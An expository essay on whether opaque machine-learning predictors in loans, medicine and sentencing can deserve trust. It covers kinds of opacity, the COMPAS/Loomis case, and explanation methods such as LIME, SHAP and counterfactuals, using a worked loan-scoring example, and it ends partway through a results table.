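# Trust in machine-learning systems and the ability to explain them

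## Opaque predictors in high-stakes decisions and the demand for explanation

In machine learning, a computer searches for a rule that fits many past cases, instead of following rules written by a person. Banks use the resulting programs to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a scan shows cancer, and employers and parole boards to help them choose between people. Many of these programs are opaque, meaning that a given person, sometimes even the developer, cannot know or understand why they produce their outputs. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes much of the difficulty to scale, because a trained model can contain millions of interdependent features, more than anyone can follow in full. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether such a program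 can deserve trust when nobody can explain its outputs, and whether it is fair to use it to make decisions about people.

### From past cases to a decision

A predictor is a trained model that turns recorded facts about a case into a score or a label. A developer building one for a lender might start with the files of several thousand past borrowers. Each file holds facts the lender had when the borrower applied, such as income and debts, and a label for whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those labels. A very simple predictor may have only a few such numbers, say one weight for income and one for debts, and a clerk could apply them with a calculator. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent advances, may have millions or billions.

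A close fit to the training cases is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well, because a flexible enough model can fit every training case by matching chance patterns in the data. The developer therefore holds some past cases back from training, runs the finished model on them and counts how often its outputs match what happened. This test is a fair guide to how the model will perform on new applicants as long as they resemble the past ones.

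The decision-maker, the person or organisation that uses a predictor's score to decide, must choose a threshold, the score that separates a yes from a no. For example, a lender's predictor might give an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 12,000 euros an estimated repayment probability of 0.62. The lender approves applications at 0.70 or above, so it refuses her. The predictor might also be opaque to her and to the loan officer who handles her file, meaning that neither can tell why the score was 0.62 and not 0.72.

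Two kinds of error are possible. If "will repay" counts as the positive answer, a false positive is an applicant who scores above the threshold, gets the loan and defaults. A false negative is an applicant who scores below it and would have repaid. (A lender trying to detect defaults may instead treat "will default" as the positive answer, which swaps the two names.) In cancer screening, a false negative is a tumour the predictor missed, and a false positive is a healthy patient the hospital calls back for further tests.

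Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and no setting removes both unless the predictor separates the two groups perfectly. Suppose the lender's scores are well calibrated, so that about 62 in 100 applicants who score around 0.62 would repay. If the lender refuses a hundred people like our applicant, it turns away about 62 who would have repaid in order to avoid about 38 who would not. Nobody knows whether she is one of the 62. The lender can see which borrowers default, but it is unlikely to learn which refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received a loan.

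A threshold of 0.70 implies that the lender loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one. Let *p* be the probability of repayment, *G* the lender's gain on a loan that the borrower repays and *L* its loss on one that goes bad. The expected return on a loan is *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G*). That fraction equals 0.70 when the lender loses 7 euros on a bad loan for every 3 euros it earns on a good one. With those amounts, the expected return at 0.62 is 0.62 × 3 − 0.38 × 7, or a loss of 0.80 euros. A lender that loses less on defaults could set its threshold at 0.60 and approve the same woman on the same score.

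Explaining her refusal might therefore involve explaining both why the predictor gave 0.62 and why the lender set the cutoff at 0.70. The score may be very hard to explain, but the cutoff is a business policy that the lender's managers could explain in a sentence, however opaque the predictor is.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Mittelstadt accepts that how a model works may not matter when its errors have little impact or when accuracy is the only concern. Few people need to know why a streaming service suggested a film. Explanations matter more in decisions about loans, diagnoses and parole, partly because several parties have a stake in the output and each has its own use for an explanation.

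The developer wants to find faults. A predictor can do well on held-out cases by relying on a pattern peculiar to the historical data, such as a loan product that the bank has since withdrawn. A developer who sees how much that product counts towards the score can repair the model before it does harm. An explanation for this purpose can be as technical as necessary, and it has to cover the predictor's general behaviour, since a fault that matters will affect more than one applicant.

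The decision-maker has the more practical problem of when to follow the score and when to overrule it. A loan officer may know something about an applicant that her file leaves out, or may suspect that an entry in it is out of date. To use that knowledge well, the officer needs some idea of what the score already reflects; otherwise he can only accept the 0.62 or discard it.

The person affected by the decision did not choose the predictor and does not operate it. Our applicant may want to know whether the lender recorded her debts correctly, whether she has grounds to challenge the refusal, or what she could change before applying again. An engineer's description of the model would give her almost none of this. A regulator wants to know whether the lender obeys the law and whether its errors affect some groups more than others. To find out, the regulator needs information about the predictor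 and the people and procedures around it, such as who tested it, on whose files, and who is responsible for it. The regulator also needs records because, as Mittelstadt points out, nobody can compute an explanation afterwards if the right data were never kept.

These interests can conflict. A lender that publishes how its scores work may give away a trade secret, or teach applicants to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Mittelstadt also lists the danger that someone will exploit people's trust with deceptive or false explanations. The lender wants its customers to accept its decisions, and a reassuring explanation of the score might persuade them whether or not it was true. This is a good reason to be careful with the common idea that explanation is valuable because it produces trust.

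### How explanation came to be tied to trust

People wanted machines that could explain themselves before machine learning existed. Early AI programs reasoned logically from explicit rules, and the steps behind a conclusion could be used to build an explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these explanations still fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to make a satisfying explanation. The programs also proved too brittle for real conditions, and the models that replaced them performed far better but provided no readable chain of steps.

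DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme on the problem in May 2017. It funded eleven teams to develop explainable models and ways of presenting explanations, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a public description of the programme, the agency wrote that soldiers would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output in their work, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's alerts to pursue.

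The word "appropriately" is important in that formula. In the evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe, volunteers performed tasks with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a conventional system for comparison. Researchers were to measure the users' satisfaction, their understanding of how the system behaved, their performance, and whether their trust was appropriate. Under such a plan, an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. If it shows the loan officer that a score rests on an entry he knows is wrong, he should trust that score less. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a simpler, commonly held assumption that making a system explicable inherently boosts users' trust in it, which leaves open whether they should trust it.

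In Europe the link took another form. On 8 April 2019 an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a public consultation on a draft that drew more than 500 comments. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and the group set out seven requirements that a system should meet to earn the name:

- human control over what the system does
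- security and reliable operation
- protection and careful handling of people's data
- transparency
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- concern for society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

The group treated explanation as part of transparency. It wanted systems and their decisions explained "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned", so explanations should suit the refused loan applicant as well as the loan officer. Under accountability, it added that people should have access to redress.

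DARPA treated explanation as a way for users to work out how far to trust a system, while the European group made it part of the definition of trustworthiness. Under that definition, a predictor that nobody can explain falls short of being trustworthy, however accurate it is. Anyone who wants to ask whether such a predictor might still deserve trust needs a definition of trustworthiness that does not require explanation from the start.

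### Use and public trust

Predictors of this kind are in ordinary use, often without the knowledge of the people they affect. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, covered tools already used to assess loan repayment, welfare eligibility and cancer risk. Only 24% of respondents had heard of the loan tools and only 18% of the welfare tools. People also consult AI themselves. The Pew Research Center (June 2026) found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, so the people using the output are also the people it concerns.

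Fewer people trust AI than use it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne's announcement of the results, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, reports that 46% were willing to trust AI (about three in five in emerging economies and two in five in advanced ones). Yet 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. People evidently rely on systems they would hesitate to say they trust, and their survey answers about trust are a poor guide to what they will do at work.

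The reluctance is much stronger for decisions about people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a 2026 survey in which fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on loans, hiring or parole without human supervision. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 63% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. When told that such systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than people but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, while 8% put accuracy first.

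The survey question was abstract, which limits what this apparent support for explanation shows. Respondents were not told how much accuracy would be lost in exchange for an explanation, or who would bear the extra errors. An applicant whom a less accurate predictor wrongly refused might judge that trade-off differently. Other answers in the same survey suggest that people want more than explanation. When the institute asked respondents what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% procedures for appealing against decisions and 61% information on how a system had reached a decision about them. None of these figures shows whether a predictor deserves trust, because the public may distrust a good one or be comfortable with a bad one.

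### Three separate questions

The question "Do we need explanations?" combines several others, which the case of the loan applicant helps to separate. One is whether the loan officer or the applicant can properly trust a predictor without knowing why it gives the scores it does. The answer depends on what trust is. A good record may be enough if trust means relying on something because it works. But if trust involves expecting goodwill or commitment, it is doubtful that a predictor is the right sort of thing to trust, with or without an explanation.

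Another question is what entitles the lender to believe that this applicant has a 62% chance of repaying, since it acts on that belief. The held-back cases may be enough evidence, or the lender may also need some understanding of how the predictor produced the score, so that it can tell when an applicant is unlike the people in the old files. This is a question about evidence, and it would arise in much the same way if the predictor forecast the weather and nobody's livelihood depended on the result.

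Fair treatment is at issue because the decision affects someone's livelihood. Even if the score is as good as any score could be and the lender has every reason to believe it, an applicant who is turned down might still have a claim to be told why, so that she can correct a mistake in her file, contest the decision or plan her next application. An explanation alone would not make her treatment fair, though, because the lender could fully and truthfully explain a predictor that performs no better than a coin toss.

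## Kinds of opacity

Our applicant does not know why the predictor gave her 0.62, and there could be three different reasons. The lender may know why and refuse to tell her. It may give her the whole formula when she lacks the statistics to follow it. Or its own developers may be unable to say why the model they trained produces that score. Jenna Burrell's much-cited *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes these sources of opacity as secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps when the developers themselves do not understand the model. Burrell attributed this last difficulty to a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over a huge number of variables and how people reason.

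### What the word means

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell sorts opacity into kinds without defining it. The usual definition comes from Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which concerns simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all of this. People can disagree about what bears on justification. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count.

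Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process, a person and a time. The lender's predictor could be opaque to the applicant but clear to its developer, or opaque to the loan officer this month and clear next month, once he has had some training. Facchini and Termine describe a different view, implicit in most technical work, that opacity is a property of the system itself and results from its inner complexity. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the number of parameters is a property of the network but makes it opaque only to those who cannot take in that many numbers.

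A more serious weakness of Humphreys's definition is that it covers what a person knows but not what she understands. A developer who has every weight of a network in a file could look up any of them and still have no idea why the network works. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, therefore also use a broader sense, in which a method is opaque to the extent that it is hard for us to understand. This sense is closer to what troubles a loan officer looking at a score of 0.62.

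### What an expert can still fail to know

The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and considers what skilled people with full access may still not know. Creel divides it into three:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that rule.
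- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew the rule their software was meant to follow, but the code contained errors that nobody in the field had noticed. They found the errors by calculating the same model with two standard software packages and comparing the results. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and reading the program would not reveal this. Similarly, the lender might have a sound rule and sound code but still refuse our applicant because a data feed had put another customer's debts in her file.

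Creel uses the division to criticise Humphreys, who had suggested that slowing an opaque computation enough for a person to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel answers that speed is not the obstacle, since even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch and anyone can inspect it afterwards. Checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and a person who did so might still not see how the steps work together to produce the result. This last point seems decisive for neural networks, where each step is only a little arithmetic.

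With learned models, we may also not know what the model has learned, which the philosopher Florian Boge separates from not knowing how it learns and computes. Beisbart and Räz give the example of networks that classify images using features unknown to us. Scientific simulations rarely raise this problem, because people wrote the equations and know what they put in. We can reduce one kind of ignorance without reducing the other. If the lender blanks out the applicants' debts in its test files and the predictor's accuracy collapses, the lender learns something about what the predictor relies on without examining its weights.

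Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge and whether they could gain it. Opacity is "shallow" when the person decided about does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, even after research. Müller adds a new category, "deep" opacity, which concerns what a body of data might reveal rather than the size of a model. If a loan applicant asks whether her bank records contain information about her health, the lender cannot honestly say no, because a later method, or a combination with other data, might extract some. Müller concludes that people cannot give properly informed consent to such uses of their data.

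That point is important for privacy, but it does not help explain why she got 0.62. Müller's claim that the experts cannot possibly know may also be too strong, since the same chapter describes differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise to published results. The noise limits what anyone can learn about one individual from those results, whatever method they use.

### Three predictors

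The definitions are easier to judge against cases. In the first case, the lender's predictor is a ten-line scorecard that adds points for income, deducts them for debts and so on, and the lender keeps it secret. The scorecard is opaque to the applicant by Humphreys's definition and shallowly opaque by Müller's, but it is not opaque to the lender's staff. All three of Creel's kinds of transparency could be present inside the bank, so an analysis restricted to experts does not address the applicant's problem. Publishing the scorecard, perhaps with a page of guidance on the arithmetic, would solve that problem.

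A neural network with a billion parameters can remain opaque even if the lender puts the parameters and code on the internet and keeps nothing secret. Someone reading one parameter a second, without stopping, would finish in about 32 years and be no closer to understanding why the network scores people as it does. The code may be short and clear, and the lender can log every calculation in the applicant's case. But the network lacks functional transparency, because nobody can state the rule it has learned in terms a person could use. Only a shorter but still faithful description of that rule, or a simpler model in the network's place, would help, and whether researchers can supply either is a technical question.

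A giant lookup table is the most awkward case. Suppose the lender records ten facts about each applicant and sorts each fact into ten bands. A table that gives a score for every combination has ten billion rows. Anyone can find our applicant's row, read off her score of 0.62, and check neighbouring rows to see what she would have scored with smaller debts. But the table is too long for anyone to read through and check whether it treats some group of applicants absurdly.

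The table is simulatable, a term Creel takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton for a model whose calculation for a prediction a person can work through in reasonable time. Creel objects that following one path through a system does not amount to understanding the system, and the table is an example. By Humphreys's definition, whether the table is opaque depends on what goes into *R*. It is completely transparent if the only relevant element is how the program got from her file to her score, but as opaque as the network if the relevant elements include whatever justifies the number in her row. The lender could even have filled in the table by running the network on every combination, so that both would give everyone the same score. A short formula that reproduced the rows would remove the opacity, but there may not be one.

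The table also shows that asking whether anyone can follow a predictor is too general, because the applicant may need to understand only her own row, while a regulator needs to understand the pattern across all the rows.

### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, often comes up in discussions of inscrutable AI, but the best-known court case about it was a dispute about secrecy. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which run from one to ten and are based on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent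 reoffending. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision in ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences that began with a total of six years' confinement.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, in part because the scoring method was proprietary and he could not check the scores' accuracy. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer would not disclose its "trade secret" algorithm. All seven justices ruled against Loomis. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) held that judges may consider COMPAS scores if they observe limits and cautions, and noted that independent factors had also supported his sentence. One of the cautions, according to the legal-technology company CloudNine, is that the developer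 has invoked secrecy to withhold how the program weighs its factors and arrives at its scores.

Loomis's complaint does not depend on COMPAS being complex. He could have made it about a ten-line scorecard, and a rule against complex models would not have helped him. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could have addressed much of the complaint by publishing the weights.

Disclosing the formula would not have fully met Loomis's demand. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The weights alone would not settle that. Creel makes a similar point about risk scores that count prior arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will carry that bias, and neither the rule nor the code will show it. To find it, a defendant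 needs disclosure of how the data was collected as well as the formula.

### Are people any less opaque?

Some philosophers think that the whole complaint about opaque machines rests on a flattering picture of human beings. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accept that transparency is desirable but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as an argument with two premises, which run roughly as follows:

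Premise 1: Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.

Premise 2: If they are, then it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Conclusion: That concern is a mistake.

Premise 1 has considerable support. According to Crooked Timber (2026), many of our own brain processes are like a black box, in that we can track what goes in and what comes out but have no access to what happens in between. A loan officer who says he refused our applicant because of her debts may sincerely believe this and still be wrong about his reasons. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) add that judges, recruiters and physicians regularly reach decisions without explaining how, and report three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

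However, the double-standard argument's premise is plausible only for the third of Burrell's sources of opacity. No one has a formula for how a judge decides, but Northpointe had one for COMPAS and kept it as a trade secret. The opacity of the human brain does not justify that secrecy, so the argument does not answer Loomis's complaint.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. If people and machines are equally opaque, one could just as well conclude that both should explain themselves better. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that in some situations a double standard is justified. At least three differences might justify one.

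We can question people about their decisions. Our applicant can ask the loan officer whether he noticed that one of her debts was nearly paid off, and he may realise that he had not. This advantage over predictors is limited, because an officer asked what he would have done with a different file can only guess. The lender, or anyone else with access to the predictor, can find out exactly what it would have done by changing one entry and running it again.

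People can also answer for their reasons, and this difference seems to matter more. A loan officer who tells an applicant that her debts are too high commits the bank to treating similar applicants alike, and his manager can hold him to it, whether or not he has correctly described what happened in his brain. Bonezzi and colleagues say that judges don't have to explain their decisions, but the Loomis ruling itself shows that this is too broad. In Wisconsin, a judge who passes sentence without explaining the reasoning has misused the court's discretion, and a higher court can correct the error. Müller concludes that nobody expects the AI to justify itself, and that people want those who use it to be able to justify the decisions they base on it. On that view, the lender has to meet the same standard with or without a predictor, so there is no double standard.

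The remaining difference is that human errors are more familiar. People know that loan officers get tired and have prejudices, and institutions have long had second opinions and appeals in response. Neural networks can fail in ways that no person would. Engineers have made them completely misidentify images by altering the images too slightly for anyone to notice. A faulty predictor also repeats its mistake on every similar file, while the mistakes of fifty loan officers vary. But familiarity has not removed prejudice from human decisions, and strange errors are a reason to test predictors more thoroughly, which is different from explaining them.

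The Psychologist quotes the conclusion of Bonezzi and colleagues that demanding more transparency from inscrutable "yet more accurate" algorithms than from people may harm social welfare, and rightly treats the qualifier about accuracy as important. A lender that wants to use this argument for its own predictor would first have to show that the predictor makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers.

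## What counts as explaining a predictor

Our applicant asks the lender why she scored 0.62, and the loan officer replies that her debts are high for her income. He could be describing the predictor in general, which gives lower scores to people who owe a lot relative to what they earn. He could be describing her own score, which would have been higher if she had owed less. Or he could be saying that borrowers in her position tend to default because one unexpected bill is enough to make them miss a payment.

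Any of these can be true while the others are false. The predictor might penalise debt heavily in most files and hardly at all in hers. It might give lower scores to people who apply late at night, if late applicants defaulted more often in the old files. "She applied at two in the morning" could then be a correct explanation of her score, although applying at that hour does not stop anyone from repaying a loan.

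Explainable AI, the field that builds tools for explaining models, mostly tries to explain predictors and their outputs. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add that researchers are sometimes more interested in the data and want to know what patterns a model has found that people had missed. But finding a pattern is not enough to explain the world. According to the medical review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, the popular tools SHAP and LIME can provide information about a model's predictions, but this information does not by itself establish a biological mechanism or a cause.

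### What philosophers mean by an explanation

On an old view, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Schuster and Boge discuss a proposal to apply this view to neural networks by treating the network's configuration as the law and the input as the circumstances. A lender that gave our applicant a billion weights and her file would then have explained her score, since she could in principle deduce 0.62 from them. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network is anything like a law. The old view also has the well-known problem that it counts some deductions from effect to cause as explanations. We can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height.

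James Woodward's causal account solves this problem with interventions. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but painting a longer shadow on the ground does not change the pole. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) sets out Woodward's conditions. An explanation needs a generalisation that relates the outcome to a cause, and a statement of the cause's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give the right outcome for the actual case and for at least one case in which changing the cause changes the outcome. A rule relating debts to scores at our applicant's income would qualify if it gave 0.62 for her actual debts and the right score for some other amount. An explanation that meets these minimum conditions is better the more what-if questions of this kind it answers correctly.

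Many philosophers add that a why-question contains a contrast, even when the speaker leaves it out. Buijsman borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose three-year-old son threw his food on the floor and said it was because he was full. That may explain why the boy threw the food instead of eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he had not left it on his plate. Our applicant might want to know why she scored 0.62 when the average applicant scores more, why she missed the 0.70 she needed, or why a colleague with the same income scored higher. Her income might partly answer the first two questions, but it cannot answer the third.

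On pragmatic accounts, what counts as an explanation also depends on who needs it and for what. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that the field should aim to give the people concerned a usable understanding of a model. Nyrup and Robinson, in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), treat explaining as communication that succeeds when it enables a particular audience to draw the inferences they need.

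In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher defends explanations that are partly false. Physicists explain how gases behave with a model in which molecules have no size, and the falsehood helps because it removes details that make little difference. Fleisher thinks a simplified account of a neural network can help in the same way.

These accounts are largely compatible, since a causal explanation can answer a contrastive question for a particular audience. They disagree mainly about truth, because Woodward requires an explanation to be approximately true and Fleisher allows deliberate falsehoods. The gas model is acceptable partly because physicists know where it is inaccurate and do not use it there. Nyrup and Robinson's emphasis on inference suggests a similar test for the lender, whose simplified explanation is good enough if the conclusions the applicant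 is likely to draw from it are true. If she hears that her debts were too high, she will conclude that smaller debts would have helped. If that is false, the explanation has misled her, even if it fairly summarizes the predictor as a whole.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

A lender could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, a predictor simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards for an opaque predictor. Rudin's argument runs roughly as follows:

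Premise 1: A post-hoc explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original.

Premise 2: Any other post-hoc explanation misdescribes the model in some cases.

Premise 3: People should not have to depend on explanations that may be wrong when the stakes are high.

Premise 4: An interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.

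Conclusion: High-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a point similar to the first premise in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, writing that if the second model is completely faithful to the first, the first is no longer a black box. This seems right for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. But a statement about a single output can be short and completely true. "You would have been approved with smaller debts" could be true of a network with a billion parameters, and someone who knew it would still be far from able to replace the network. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands.

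The fourth premise is a factual claim, and whether it holds probably depends on the data. Rudin was mainly thinking of tables of meaningful facts, such as loan files and criminal records. Her best-known example is a set of rules, a few lines long, that predicts re-arrest from only age, sex and previous offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case.

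Simple models are sometimes less accurate, though. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared five kinds of model on 24 datasets. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the best of the four more complex kinds averaged 82.7%. With a gap of that size, a lender using the simple model would make 35 more mistakes per thousand applicants. Thackshanaramana used default settings throughout, and a more carefully designed simple model might close the gap. A lender can find out by building both models and testing them on cases not used to build them.

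### Three ways to explain an opaque predictor

LIME approximates a predictor in the neighbourhood of one case. For our applicant it works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of her file, with the income and debts changed at random.
2. Run the predictor on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles her real file.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the recorded scores, so that it fits best where the weights are largest.
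5. Report the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

The method works on any predictor because it needs only the outputs. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts a patient has flu. LIME might list sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The fourth step is the weak one because a weighted sum fits badly wherever the predictor's scores bend or jump, or where the effect of one fact depends on another.

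SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. SHAP applies the rule to facts about the applicant, dividing among them the difference between her score and the average score. Suppose the lender's predictor uses only income and debts, and the average score is 0.75. If we keep her income and fill in other applicants' debts one at a time, the scores average 0.70. If we keep her debts and fill in other applicants' incomes, they average 0.72. With her own income and debts, the score is 0.62.

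How much her income matters depends on whether we add it first or second. Adding it first moves the score from 0.75 to 0.70, a change of −0.05. Adding it after her debts moves the score from 0.72 to 0.62, a change of −0.10. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, so income contributes −0.075. Her debts change the score by −0.03 if we add them first and by −0.08 if we add them second, so they contribute −0.055. The two contributions sum to −0.13, which is the gap between her score of 0.62 and the average of 0.75.

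The sum that accounts for her score depends partly on a convention. Her income alone would lower the score by 0.05 and her debts alone by 0.03, which together would give 0.67. The remaining drop of 0.05 comes from having a low income and high debts together. The rule assigns half of it to each, though nothing in the predictor corresponds to that equal split. The contributions also depend on the comparison group, and would change if the lender compared her only with the people it had approved. With twenty facts there are over a million combinations, so SHAP software relies on shortcuts and estimates.

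A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to change. If our applicant had owed 8,000 euros instead of 12,000, the score would have been 0.71, and the lender would have approved the loan. A program finds such a statement by searching for a small change that takes the score over the threshold. Someone has to decide what counts as small, for example whether 4,000 euros less debt is a smaller change than 4,000 euros more income.

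According to the Shapley calculation, income lowered her score more than debts did, yet the counterfactual includes only debts. The two are consistent because the Shapley values explain the gap between her score and the average applicant's, while the counterfactual concerns the gap between her score and the threshold.

Buijsman points out that counterfactual tools also provide less than Woodward's account requires, since they describe one altered case and no generalisation. The same counterfactual is true whether her score rises evenly as her debts fall or jumps when they reach exactly 8,000 euros. If it rises evenly, it rises by 0.0225 for every 1,000 euros, and she would reach 0.70 with debts of about 8,400. If there is a jump at 8,000, paying her debts down to 8,400 might not raise her score at all.

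### Who vouches for the explainer?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the predictor did. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have argued that we can never establish this by making predictors transparent, because the explaining method itself needs someone to vouch for it. Buijsman quotes their argument at length, and it can be set out in steps:

The first premise is that a person is justified in believing an explanation of a predictor only if they have a reason to think the explainer describes the predictor correctly.

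Premise 2: The explainer's output, however clear, is no such reason, because the explainer may ignore variables that matter or group cases misleadingly.

Premise 3: Only an account of how the explainer works could supply the reason, and that account would need vouching for in its turn.

Conclusion: Adding explainers never makes the predictor transparent.

Buijsman replies that the argument mixes two worries. The first is that the explainer may itself be opaque. This is generally untrue; anyone can read the five steps of LIME, for example. The second is that a clear method may still give a wrong description. Buijsman sees no reason why this should lead to an endless regress. To check the counterfactual, the lender enters debts of 8,000 euros and sees whether the score is 0.71. This requires access to the predictor but no further explainer, so the third premise is false.

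Buijsman also thinks that the fidelity of methods that score each input's importance is not directly in question, because they correctly represent part of the predictor's behaviour. This claim is more doubtful, because even when a contribution of −0.055 for debts is calculated correctly, it can be unclear what our applicant may conclude from it.

Some philosophers think faithfulness matters less than others in this debate assume. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that people explain official decisions to one another in terms of beliefs and aims, never brain processes. We predict a chess computer's next move in the same way, by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli concludes that this kind of explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided the explanation also tracks the system's behaviour.

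The proviso matters. An explanation can be faithful to a predictor's behaviour, correctly predicting its output for altered files, without describing any of the calculations inside. Zerilli drops only the requirement to describe the calculations. That seems reasonable for our applicant, who has no use for the weights. But the lender still has to test whether "your debts were too high for your income" accurately describes what the predictor does.

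A faithful explanation can also fail to show that an output is right. Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists built to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs, using features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Durán argues that it would be circular to justify a classification by citing the same functions that produced it. An accurate description of this network would mainly help to show how bad the grounds for its classifications are.

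### Checking explanations without an answer key

Counterfactual explanations can be checked directly because each one makes a definite prediction about an output. Most other explanations allow no such check, so Schuster and Boge propose two tests of consistency. First, a method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Second, methods that pass the first test and have the same purpose should agree about the case being explained.

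Popular methods have failed both tests. Schuster and Boge cite experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. Many of the maps looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights, so they can hardly have shown what it learned in training. In other studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that passing the tests would not prove an explanation correct, since several methods can share a fault. Passing them also doesn't protect against deliberate deception, because whoever controls a model can make its explanations look harmless.

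Researchers can test explanation methods on artificial data, because they know how much each input truly matters. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tables with 20 columns, only five or six of which affected the outcome, and trained neural networks on them. Katakam then compared the importance that LIME and SHAP gave each column with its true importance, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that a method put the columns in exactly the right order and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the true one.

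| How the columns determined the outcome | LIME: rank correlation | SHAP: rank correlation | LIME: weight on irrelevant columns | SHAP: weight on irrelevant columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weighted sums | 0.70 | 0.64 | 17% | 16% |
| Curved effects of a few columns | 0.36 | 0.51 | 62% | 41% |
| Mostly products of two columns | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% | 50% |

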